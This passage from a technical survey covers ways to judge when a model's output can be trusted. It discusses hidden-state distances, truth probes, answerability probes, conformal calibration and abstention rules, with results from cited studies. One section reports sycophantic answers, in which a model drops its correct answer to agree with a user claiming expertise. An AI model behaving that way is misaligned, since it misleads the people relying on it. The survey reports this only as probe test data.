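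The model was more accurate on examples closer to their neighbours when the labels matched. On the three sentence-pair tasks, it was less accurate on closer examples when the labels differed, presumably because it wrongly carried over the neighbour's label. On ANLI, 65% of the examples had a neighbour with a different label, so a user would have done worse by trusting the model more on familiar-looking inputs. The user can't tell in advance which group an input belongs to without knowing its correct label.

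### Mahalanobis distance on hidden states

A model that writes free text has no fixed classes, so the usual method fits a single Gaussian to a reference collection of texts. It averages the hidden states of each text's tokens into one vector, then computes the mean and covariance of these vectors. The score of a new answer is the Mahalanobis distance of its averaged vector from that mean. The relative version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad background collection.

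Hidden-state distance works poorly as a signal of when to trust a language model's output. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven data sets. They used a scale where 0 matches abstaining at random and 1 matches abstaining on the worst answers first. Most scores were near zero or below. The one exception was school mathematics problems, and even there the model's own probability for its answer did better.

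Their replacement makes three changes. First, it measures a distance for every token and averages the distances, whereas the usual method averages the hidden states and measures one distance. Suppose an answer has two tokens whose hidden states, in some direction, lie 5 standard deviations above and 5 below the mean. Averaging the states first gives a distance of 0 in that direction, which makes the answer look ordinary, while measuring each token first gives two squared distances of 25, which average to 25.

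The second change is to the reference collection. The original training text is usually unavailable, and a model may handle parts of it badly anyway. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore had the model answer questions with known answers, then fitted the Gaussian only to tokens from the good responses. This selection raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the data sets. It also means the distance now measures how far an answer is from the model's earlier good responses instead of from its training data.

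Third, the method uses every layer. Middle layers usually gave the best distances, but the best layer varied with the task. The method therefore compresses the distances from all the layers to ten numbers and fits a linear regression that predicts the quality of the answer. The regression can also take the answer's probability as an input. These are results for Llama, using relative distances:

| Data set | Answer probability | Distances | Both |
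|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The distances helped most with mathematics and exam questions. For general knowledge, they were much worse than probability and added almost nothing to it. The gain in mathematics also appeared with Gemma, where combining the distances with probability scored 0.669, compared with 0.425 for probability alone. On exam questions, Gemma's combined score was 0.769, slightly below the 0.784 for probability alone.

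The method added 5% to 8% to the model's running time, while methods that generate several answers and compare them added 315% to 700%. A few hundred graded answers were enough to get most of the benefit.

However, the regression's performance depends on the kind of question used to train it. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on the other data sets and tested it on TruthfulQA, the combined score fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below probability alone. On exam questions, it still reached 0.681. A different way of combining the two signals, which relied more on probability, scored higher on both, with 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on the exams.

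The regression also makes it hard to interpret the success as support for distance itself as a signal. Because it is fitted to graded answers, it can count a large distance at one layer as evidence against an answer and a large distance at another as evidence for it. The results therefore show that the pattern of distances across layers carries information about correctness, but not that an answer close to the reference collection is likely to be true. Trained truth probes predict correctness directly from the hidden states, without using distance.

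### Forty-six scores on the same answers

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It tested 46 scores on three models and four tasks (12 dataset-model pairs). The tasks were answering short factual questions, writing long factual passages, staying faithful to a supplied text, and refusing questions about things that don't exist.

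The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 pairs. A third density score, designed to be less sensitive to stray reference examples, was among the five worst in 7. All three are whole-answer scores without the regression, so the result agrees with what Vazhentsev and colleagues found before their changes. Agnimo and colleagues advise against using such scores by default unless a test on the user's own data supports them.

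They suggest that this is because a false answer comes from the same model as a true one, so it need not look unusual inside that model. In the image tests, a photograph of a new kind of animal came from outside the model. But when a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, both the sentence and the city are familiar, and the hidden states may be as typical as those for Canberra.

Even if true and false answers produce different hidden states, variation in irrelevant directions can hide the difference, as it did in the image networks. Each hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers. If these numbers were independent and Gaussian, and a false answer shifted the state by three standard deviations in a single direction, Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only about 0.53. A score based only on that direction would reach 0.98.

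Agnimo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of layer, reference collection and compression method could also have made the density scores perform worse. No other score was reliable everywhere. For a given model, the ranking of the scores on one task had almost no relation to their ranking on another. The scores that performed best overall used the probability of the answer, sometimes together with a comparison of several generated answers.

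When the larger Llama model had to stay faithful to a supplied text, the number of tokens in its answer predicted hallucination better than any of the 46 scores, with an AUROC of 0.75. The share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Longer answers have more chances to include a mistake, so tests of a distance on long answers should check that it adds information beyond length.

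The comparison uses Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which are small, old models from 2023. Agnimo and colleagues chose them because people had already marked the hallucinations in their answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues' models are newer but no larger, and RedPajama-INCITE also dates from 2023. The same scores may not rank in the same order on the far larger models in use today.

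### Density among a model's own answers

Density can also be measured among a model's own answers, which requires neither the training text nor the hidden states. In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They used a separate sentence encoder to turn each answer into a list of numbers. They could then check whether an answer lay in a dense region, close to other answers of similar meaning, or in a sparse one.

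They compared correct and false answers to the same questions, grouped by how many of the 20 answers were false:

| Share of answers that were false | Where the correct answers lay |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | in denser regions, closer to the average answer |
| 50% to 75% | in slightly denser regions, but farther from the average answer |
| Above 75% | in sparser regions, farther from the average answer |

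The reversal follows from how the measure works. Its density score is the average squared distance from an answer to its five nearest neighbours. Suppose 16 of the 20 answers are "Canberra" and 4 are "Sydney". Each "Canberra" has at least five near-copies, but each "Sydney" has only three, so two of its five nearest neighbours are distant. The false answers therefore lie in a sparser region. If 16 answers are "Sydney" and 4 are "Canberra", the correct answers lie in the sparser region and appear less reliable.

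The middle row probably reflects disagreement among the false answers. Suppose 8 answers say Canberra and the other 12 are split evenly between Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Canberra is the densest group even though 60% of the answers are false. But the false answers may pull the average away from Canberra, especially if they are close in meaning.

A user who knew which row applied could allow for the reversal, but they would need to know how many of the answers are false. Phillips and colleagues suggest first measuring how widely the 20 answers are spread and distrusting the whole batch if the spread is large. This works when a model is wrong in many different ways, but not when it keeps giving the same false answer, because the batch is then as compact as a batch of correct answers.

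They found this problem in practice when they replaced a model's default answer with the least suspicious of its 20 answers. They tested this on questions where the 20 included both true and false answers. The replacement lowered GPT-4o mini's rate of false answers to medical exam questions by about 9 percentage points. It did not help Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, because when that model's default answer was wrong, very few of its other answers were right.

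## Language models: reading truth from hidden states

The distance between two hidden states depends on all the ways they differ, and most of those differences, such as topic and style, have little to do with truth. A probe trained on labelled hidden states can learn which direction in feature space correlates with truth and give the other directions no weight.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second depends on the topic and runs from −10 to 10. A true statement about cities at (1, 8) is 2 away from a false one about cities at (−1, 8), but 16 away from a true one about animals at (1, −8). Grouping these statements by distance therefore groups them by topic. A probe with a weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the second scores both true statements 1 and the false one −1.

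Relying on labels is also a probe's weakness, because the probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may be truth or something that happened to correlate with truth in that dataset.

### Training a truth probe

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an early truth probe in 2023, on simple statements about six topics, including cities and animals. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect true and false statements in about equal numbers, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and a version with the wrong country.
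2. Run each statement through the language model and save the hidden state h of its last token at one layer. Earlier tokens won't do, because their hidden states can't reflect the words that come after them.
3. Fit a classifier to the saved states and their labels. The simplest is p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.
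4. Test the classifier on held-out statements, repeat the procedure at other layers, and keep the layer that works best.

Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network instead of the single weighted sum. They also held out one topic at a time, so a probe tested on animal statements was trained only on other topics.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and others introduced another method, P(True), which needs no training. It puts the statement into a multiple-choice question and compares the probabilities the model gives to "correct" and "incorrect", so it uses the model's output instead of its hidden states.

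### Less familiar text, weaker truth signals

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the truth signal in feature space survives when the input looks less like the training text. They applied a linear probe, a small-network probe and P(True) to each of ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and question-answer pairs from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, whose questions take some reasoning.

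Most of the models' training text is unavailable, so Haller and colleagues measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is high when the model predicts a text badly:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, and so on. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10; if it gives every token 1/50, its perplexity is 50. The OLMo models' training text is public, so they also counted how often six-token sequences from the statements occur in it. The correlation between these counts and perplexity was −0.69, and the main result held when they used the counts instead of perplexity.

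They then altered the statements in five ways. These are the effects on the small-network probe for Llama 3.1 8B, using the simple statements:

| Alteration | Perplexity | AUROC for truth |
|---|---|---|
| One to five typos | rises | falls in proportion |
| Stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters | rises | falls in proportion |
| Unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") | rises | falls in proportion |
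| Translation into French or Spanish | hardly changes | falls |
| Negation | hardly changes | hardly changes |

All three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the unaltered statements. The translation row suggests that perplexity alone is not enough to decide when to trust a probe, because a French statement can have perplexity as low as the English original's while its truth is harder to read from the hidden states.

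Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of AUROC against perplexity. For the small-network probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −0.43 on the simple statements and −1.76 on MMLU. They call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so the figures are safer for ranking the declines than for judging their size.

The AUROC also declined on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly. It started higher than it did for all the questions but fell at least as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53. Both slopes cover more subjects than the −1.76 slope. The most familiar subjects were not the most robust. World history had a lower perplexity than sociology but a much steeper slope, although its questions are also more than ten times as long.

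### Why they retrained the probe

A probe trained on clean statements can fail on altered ones because true and false statements have become harder to separate, or because they are just as separable but along a different direction. To test which explanation holds, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version and evaluated it on held-out statements with the same alteration. If only the direction had changed, retraining should have restored the probe's performance. AUROC was still lower after retraining, which is evidence that the hidden states separate true from false statements less well.

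Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. When Haller and colleagues trained probes on negated statements, the probes did about as well as on the originals, so the earlier failure came from the probe, not the representation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes another such failure. A probe fitted only on cases where the model gives the answer its instructions prescribe can't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, so it can fail elsewhere even though a linear classifier could still recover the truth.

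Retraining does not rule out two other explanations. Random typos can damage the one word a statement depends on, and if a typo turns one name or number into another, the label may be wrong. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the clean statements and kept it for the altered ones, so they would have missed a signal that moved to a later layer.

The choice of layers matters most for their most surprising result, that the largest model was the most fragile. The slope on simple statements was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, −0.43 for the 8B version and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. One possible cause is that they tested only layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 and two near the end. The 70B model has 80 layers, so they left out its whole middle, where a later study of a similar model found its best probe. Another possible cause is that a larger model predicts odd text better, so the same typos raise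 its perplexity less and make its slope steeper. This is less likely, because P(True) uses the same perplexities, and by that method the 70B model was less fragile than the 8B one, with a slope of −0.37 compared with −0.64.

Text with punctuation marks every five characters is rare in practice, and Haller and colleagues say that natural rewording would be a better test. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) tests the effect of natural rewording on models' answers, but not on their hidden states. It trains a generator to reword questions without changing their meaning, and the new wordings caused errors on questions the models had answered correctly before. Larger models made fewer errors on a single rewording but still failed on some of the worst rewordings.

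### Do truth directions transfer?

Several studies have found that a truth probe trained on one subject works on others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

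The same probes failed on sycophantic answers, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on every kind of data together, including sycophantic answers, did well on each kind.

This is possible if several directions carry information about truth. Suppose that for facts, truth shows up in directions 1 and 2, and for sycophantic answers in directions 1 and 3. A probe trained on facts may rely mostly on direction 2 and fail on sycophantic answers. Training it on both favours direction 1, which they share. Ying and colleagues conclude that a failed transfer doesn't prove that a shared direction is missing. Such training requires labelled examples of each kind of failure, though, and the probe may still miss a new kind.

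How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on negated ones. At layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The same procedure worked in the middle layers. Two studies of the same model could therefore report opposite results because they chose different layers.

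Probes trained on simpler statements do poorly on harder ones at any layer. In one task, a probe judges whether a statement such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names, is true. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained the information, but training on lists of two wasn't enough to locate it.

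Probes sometimes appear to transfer, or fail to transfer, because of how statements are worded. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 with a classifier that receives only the words. After training on number comparisons, the word classifier was right about Spanish–English translations 49% of the time, while the probes on Llama 2 13B and 70B were both right 97% of the time, so wording can't explain the probes' transfer. But in a transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than", the word classifier got every statement wrong, presumably because a large first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. The 70B probe was right 55% of the time and the 13B probe only 7%, so the 13B probe had apparently learned much the same shortcut.

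In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) built a training set that keeps a probe from relying on some shortcuts, such as answer length. They took a model's own answers, added the word "True" or "False" to each, and trained a probe to detect whether the added word was right. Half of the correct answers got "True" and half got "False", and the wrong answers were split the same way. Even if wrong answers tend to be long, length doesn't help the probe, because a long answer is as likely to have the right word as the wrong one.

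They trained the probes on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and tested them on two other question sets without retraining. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one set and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. An ordinary correctness probe did worse in five of the six tests, although it had done better on TriviaQA for two of the three models. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the balancing may not explain all of the improvement. An AUROC of 0.57 is of little use for deciding when to abstain.

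Haller and colleagues' result is compatible with these findings. They kept the facts, changed the surface of the text and retrained the probe, whereas the transfer studies mostly used clean text on new subjects without retraining. A single direction can separate true from false statements about cities, physics and fiction in clean English, yet do so less well when the text is full of typos. A direct test would apply a probe trained on many subjects to altered text, without retraining, and search every layer.

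### What a probe adds to cheaper signals

A probe, like a distance measure, is useful only if it adds information beyond the model's own confidence. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states improved a baseline built from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, because the baseline was already close to perfect.

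The difficulty of the question is another signal that is easy to obtain. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correctness was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from the prompt alone, a difference within the noise. The paper gives a reason to expect this. A model's hidden states must contain its decision to refuse, because the model makes that decision. But whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the model isn't guaranteed to represent whether its answer is correct.

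*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines hidden states early in a model's reasoning, before it has stated an answer. Across questions, they added little to a baseline that already included question difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. Hidden states may therefore be more useful for choosing among several attempts than for deciding which questions to leave unanswered.

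### When the model answers anyway

Some questions have no correct answer, for example because they ask about an unknown future or rest on a false premise. In one experiment, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B separated such questions from answerable ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 97.4%. The model itself abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

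It also abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions, or 27.4%, so whether it abstained was almost unrelated to answerability. The unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly farther towards the unanswerable side than those it declined. This may be because the most obviously unanswerable questions are philosophical ones that invite discussion. A reply that sets out several views may be reasonable, but it would probably count as a failure to abstain. A small language model sorted the replies, and only 15 were checked manually, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

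The 97.4% also overstates how well the probe detects answerability as such. The questions came from SelfAware, a set whose answerable and unanswerable questions differ in subject and vocabulary. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compared SelfAware with CREPE, in which both kinds of question come from the same Reddit forum and the unanswerable ones contain a false premise. These are AUROCs for recognising unanswerable questions, over five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters:

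| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

On the natural questions, the probe still outperforms confidence, but its score falls far below its earlier near-perfect level. Probes trained on SelfAware still reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so the two datasets share some signal beyond vocabulary. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that such signals transfer well within one kind of unanswerability, such as information missing from the question, but does not resolve how far different kinds share a signal.

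A high answerability score doesn't mean that the answer will be right. On Wagner's SelfAware questions, the probe scored answerable questions nearly the same whether the model got them right or wrong. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones but barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. A user who wants to avoid both wrong answers to answerable questions and answers to unanswerable ones needs both signals.

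*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models answer even when their hidden states contain a warning. It studies ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of the reply, it compares the model's scores for the most likely word that starts an answer and the most likely word that starts an abstention. The difference between the two scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the answer word still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

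They then put an adjustable gate on each component of the model and trained the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the others. They pushed all the gates open, then all closed, to see which ones resisted. About 5% of the components mattered. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and often do not reverse the decision to answer.

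When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstaining components up to a thousandfold, the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered hardly changed. Weakness therefore can't be the only problem with the later signals, which they describe as too weak. The components do contain usable information, since a small network trained on their activations made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model alone. The gain also appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

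Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between information and behaviour when they added truth directions to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Directions specific to one kind of truth mostly made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while the direction shared by all kinds made it favour them slightly less. The direction that works best for a probe may therefore contribute little to the model's answers.

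Telling the model to be careful doesn't solve the problem either. When Wagner instructed a model to check every question for false premises, it challenged 57% of the questions that had none. When the model received that instruction only for questions the probe had flagged, the share of its challenges that were justified tripled.

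## Turning the signals into a decision to answer or abstain

The threshold c/(1 + c) applies to a probability, so a user has to convert the feature distance into one first. A distance of 3.8 can go with reliable outputs in one model and bad errors in another. The user therefore needs labelled examples that the model did not train on to estimate how likely an error is at each distance.

### Conformal calibration step by step

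*Conformal calibration* makes this connection without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. Hu and colleagues apply it to predicted energies in five steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model has not trained on. Training examples won't do, because the model has already fitted their answers and each is at distance zero from itself.
2. For each one, measure the distance d to its nearest training examples and the size of the model's error.
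3. Divide the error by the distance.
4. Sort the n ratios and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the user will accept. Call this ratio f.
5. For a new input at distance d, report the prediction plus or minus f × d.

Suppose there are nine calibration molecules, with ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.0, 4.0 and 7.0, and the user accepts a miss in 20% of cases. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so f is the eighth ratio, 4.0. A new molecule at distance 3 gets an interval of ±12, and one at distance 10 gets ±40. A chemist who can tolerate an error of 20 would act on predictions up to a distance of 5 and abstain beyond it.

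If the new molecule comes from the same source as the other nine, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined order. In eight of these places it is no larger than the eighth-smallest of the old ratios, so the interval contains the true value at least 80% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the distance is a poor guide to error, though the intervals are then needlessly wide. A stricter target of 95% needs at least 19 calibration molecules, because with nine, f would have to be the tenth-smallest ratio, which doesn't exist.

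On the QM9 molecules, Hu and colleagues' conformal intervals contained 65% of the true values, against a target of 68%. Intervals from an ensemble of four networks contained 55%. Intervals based on feature distance and Janet and colleagues' assumption of normal errors contained 78%, so they were too wide. The coverage of the conformal intervals differed from the target by about 5 percentage points with 54 calibration molecules and by 1 point with about 1,100.

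Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, which counts neighbours with conflicting labels at every layer, also judges a new input by its rank among calibration examples.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, but a user who abstains on some inputs acts only on the rest. Suppose the intervals contain the true value for 84% of near molecules and 96% of far ones. With equal numbers of each, the coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. A chemist who acts only on the near molecules will find the true value outside the interval 16% of the time.

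For a classifier, conformal calibration returns a set of labels instead of an interval, and the natural rule is to answer only when the set contains a single label. Suppose there are two possible labels and 100 inputs. For 80 inputs the set contains both labels, so it always includes the right one. For the other 20 it contains one label, which is wrong five times. The sets contain the right label 95% of the time, but only 75% of the answers are correct.

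A change in the inputs is a bigger problem, because the counting argument holds only if the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set. A user who was sure of that would have much less reason to measure distance. Such a change is why Hu and colleagues' intervals failed on the molecules with fluorine. The errors grew faster than the distances, but f kept the value set using the familiar molecules.

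The direct remedy is to take the calibration examples from the place where the model will be used. A hospital that receives slides from a new laboratory could have a pathologist label some of them and then recompute f. The guarantee then holds for that laboratory's slides until something else changes.

### Similarity, distance and magnitude

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, Findings of the ACL, July 2026) changes how the classifier computes its probability, so that an unfamiliar input gets a low probability before any threshold applies. The method trains a small network, the adaptor, on the language model's hidden states and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The adaptor compresses each text to 1,000 features and computes a new score for each class. The three quantities named in the title then determine the probability.

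*Similarity*, q, is the number of training examples that match the new input before the first mismatch, counting outward from the nearest in the adaptor's feature space. An example matches if the adaptor classified it correctly and put it in the same class as the new input. If the output is "positive" and the three nearest reviews are correctly classified positive ones, but the fourth is a negative review that the adaptor misclassified, then q is 3, even if the next hundred match. If the nearest example doesn't match, q is 0.

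*Distance*, d, depends on how far away the nearest training example is, compared with what is usual for held-out calibration examples. For each class, find the share of calibration examples that are farther from their nearest training example than the new input is from its own. The smallest of these shares is d. If 70% of negative reviews and 60% of positive ones are farther out, d is 0.6. Despite its name, d is large for near inputs and small for far ones, and it reaches 0 when the input is farther out than every calibration example of some class. (Calibration examples with a q of 0 don't count here, because Schmaltz treats them as out-of-distribution.)

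*Magnitude* is the ordinary class score, z. The probability of class i is

SDM_i = (2 + q)^(d × z_i) / [(2 + q)^(d × z₁) + … + (2 + q)^(d × z_C)],

where C is the number of classes.

Softmax is the special case in which d is 1 and 2 + q equals e, which makes q about 0.718. No real input has this value, because q is a whole number. Softmax in effect treats every input as if it were right beside the training data and had slightly less than one matching neighbour.

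Take two classes with scores of 3 and 1. Softmax gives the first class e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88, whatever the input. The new formula gives:

| Matching neighbours, q | d = 1 (near) | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 | d = 0 (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

With no matching neighbour and a large distance, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50, the same as a coin toss. A d of 0 overrides everything else, while a q of 0 only weakens the output. As long as d is above 0, the formula changes the confidence but not which class scores highest.

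The adaptor's training loss uses the same formula. Training starts with plain softmax, and the software recomputes q and d for every training example after each pass through the data.

### A rule for answering

A high probability from this formula is not enough to justify an answer. With scores of 11 and 1, an input with no matching neighbour and a d of 1 still gets 0.999. Schmaltz therefore adds a second condition, based on a rescaled count:

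q′ = the smaller of q and (2 + q)^p,

where p is the new probability of the predicted class. An input with a q of 98 has a q′ of about 95 when p is 0.99 and only 25 when p is 0.7. When q is 0, q′ is 0 too.

The software then looks for the smallest cut-off on q′ that makes the remaining calibration examples reliable, raising it step by step. At each step, it groups the calibration examples above the cut-off by true class and sets each class's threshold at the probability that 95% of its examples exceed. It stops when every class's threshold is at least 0.95. A new input gets an answer only if its q′ is above the cut-off and its probability is above the threshold for its predicted class.

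For movie reviews and a small language model, the cut-off was 52.2, so an input needs at least 53 matching neighbours in a row. Sometimes no cut-off works, and the system abstains on every input. The lack of a workable cut-off is a useful warning because it shows up in the calibration data, before anyone has acted on an output.

This rule works better under a shift than ordinary conformal calibration does. Schmaltz explains that if a new source of text produces many more inputs with a q or d of 0, the system rejects them, and the reliability of the rest need not change. Conformal calibration applied to all inputs together does not separate these inputs from the rest. But Schmaltz accepts that no method can stay calibrated under every shift, and this one assumes that the inputs above the cut-off are still as easy as the calibration examples were.

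That assumption would fail for the dogs in Yucen Li and colleagues' experiment. The dogs' features fall among those of the cats, so all three quantities would support the wrong answer.

Adding labelled examples later may help. A user can add them to the stored training set without retraining the adaptor, even if their labels are outside the original classes. For example, if a user adds a few examples of dogs as a new class and the next dog input is closest to one of them, its q is 0 and the system abstains.

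### Tests on reviews, posts and statements

Schmaltz trained adaptors on two tasks. The first is to judge whether a movie review is positive. Training and calibration used 18,000 reviews, and the test data were 1,583 more reviews and 4,750 social media posts, which differ from the reviews in length, topic and style. The second task is to judge whether statements from Azaria and Mitchell are true. The 6,000 statements for training and calibration came from templates, while a language model wrote the 245 test statements and people labelled them. The test statements look as simple to a reader as the templated ones, but they are harder to classify automatically.

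These results are for Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Each cell shows the share of inputs the model answered and its accuracy on them. The target accuracy was 95%.

| Method | Reviews | Social media posts | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's own softmax | 98%, 0.93 | 96%, 0.78 | 97%, 0.84 |
| Adaptor with softmax | 84%, 0.99 | 9%, 0.85 | 41%, 0.87 |
| Adaptor with conformal sets | 90%, 0.98 | 32%, 0.68 | 52%, 0.79 |
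| Bayesian last layer | 82%, 0.99 | 7%, 0.94 | 38%, 0.88 |
| Similarity-Distance-Magnitude | 68%, 0.99 | 1%, 1.00 | 12%, 1.00 |

On familiar reviews, every method with an extra layer met the target, and Schmaltz's method answered the fewest. Only that method met the target on the two shifted sets, by rejecting 99% of the posts and 88% of the statements. The conformal sets did worst of the methods with an extra layer, as expected when the calibration examples no longer resemble the inputs.

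The perfect scores are based on few answers. Twelve per cent of 245 statements is about 29, and a method with an underlying accuracy of 90% would get all 29 right about one time in twenty. The system answered "true" every time and abstained on every statement it would have called false, so it would not have helped someone find false statements.

Whether so much abstaining is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a mistake. A threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a penalty of 19. At that penalty, Schmaltz's method earns about 1 point per 100 posts, the Bayesian layer loses about 1, and the language model's own softmax loses over 300. At a penalty of 4, the Bayesian layer scores higher on both shifted sets, with about 5 points against 1 on the posts and 15 against 12 on the statements. On ordinary reviews, the adaptor with softmax earns more at either penalty. The new formula is therefore worth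 using mainly where the penalty for a mistake is very high and a shift is likely.

Results for Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, are less favourable. On the statements, no cut-off reached 95% on the calibration data, so the system answered none of them. With the target lowered to 94%, it answered 19% with an accuracy of 0.96. On the posts, it answered 2% with an accuracy of 0.95, while the Bayesian layer answered 12% with an accuracy of 0.96. However, the Bayesian layer's accuracy was less even across the two answers, and only 79% of its "negative" answers were right. Schmaltz requires 95% separately for each predicted class and each true class, which matters when the two answers lead to different actions.

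Including the neighbour count in the formula let the Phi model answer more reviews at the same accuracy. When Schmaltz kept d but fixed the base at e, as in softmax, the model answered 54% of the reviews with an accuracy of 0.99. The full formula with a plain cut-off of 0.95 answered 81% at the same accuracy. Distance alone can only lower a probability, which makes the system too cautious. Matching neighbours raise the probability again where the evidence is good.

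For real use, Schmaltz recommends also lowering d by a margin that grows as comparable calibration examples become scarce:

ε = √( ln(2/(1 − α)) / (2n) ),

where α is here the target accuracy and n is the number of calibration examples, in the class with the fewest, whose q′ is no higher than the new input's. At a target of 95%, the margin is 0.04 for 1,000 such examples and 0.19 for 50. The tests above left this out, so in practice the system would answer even less often.

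### Combining ranks

A simpler way to combine a density score with the output probability is *rank fusion*, which averages their ranks. Adding the raw values would be meaningless because they are on different scales. The log-density of an input's features might be −2,900 and its probability 0.85. The rank on each score is the fraction of correctly classified calibration examples that the new input exceeds. With 100 such examples, an input with a higher probability than 60 of them but a higher density than only 2 gets an average rank of 0.31. An input that exceeds 30 on probability and 40 on density gets 0.35, so it counts as more reliable despite its lower probability.

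The ranks should come from a fixed calibration set. If the software ranked each day's inputs against one another, a day of entirely unfamiliar slides would look the same as an ordinary day.

Converting scores to ranks also discards how far an input is from the training data. In the example above, moving the first input to an almost empty part of feature space could lower its density rank from 0.02 to 0 and its average from 0.31 to 0.30. In Schmaltz's formula, the same move could lower the probability to 0.5. Shin and Kim's Canary instead adds the logarithms of the confidence and distance percentiles, which gives very low ranks more influence. With that design, distance improved the AUROC for detecting errors by less than 0.01 on the networks described earlier. A fused rank is also not a probability, so the user still needs labelled examples to choose a cut-off.

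### Agreement with a second model's neighbours

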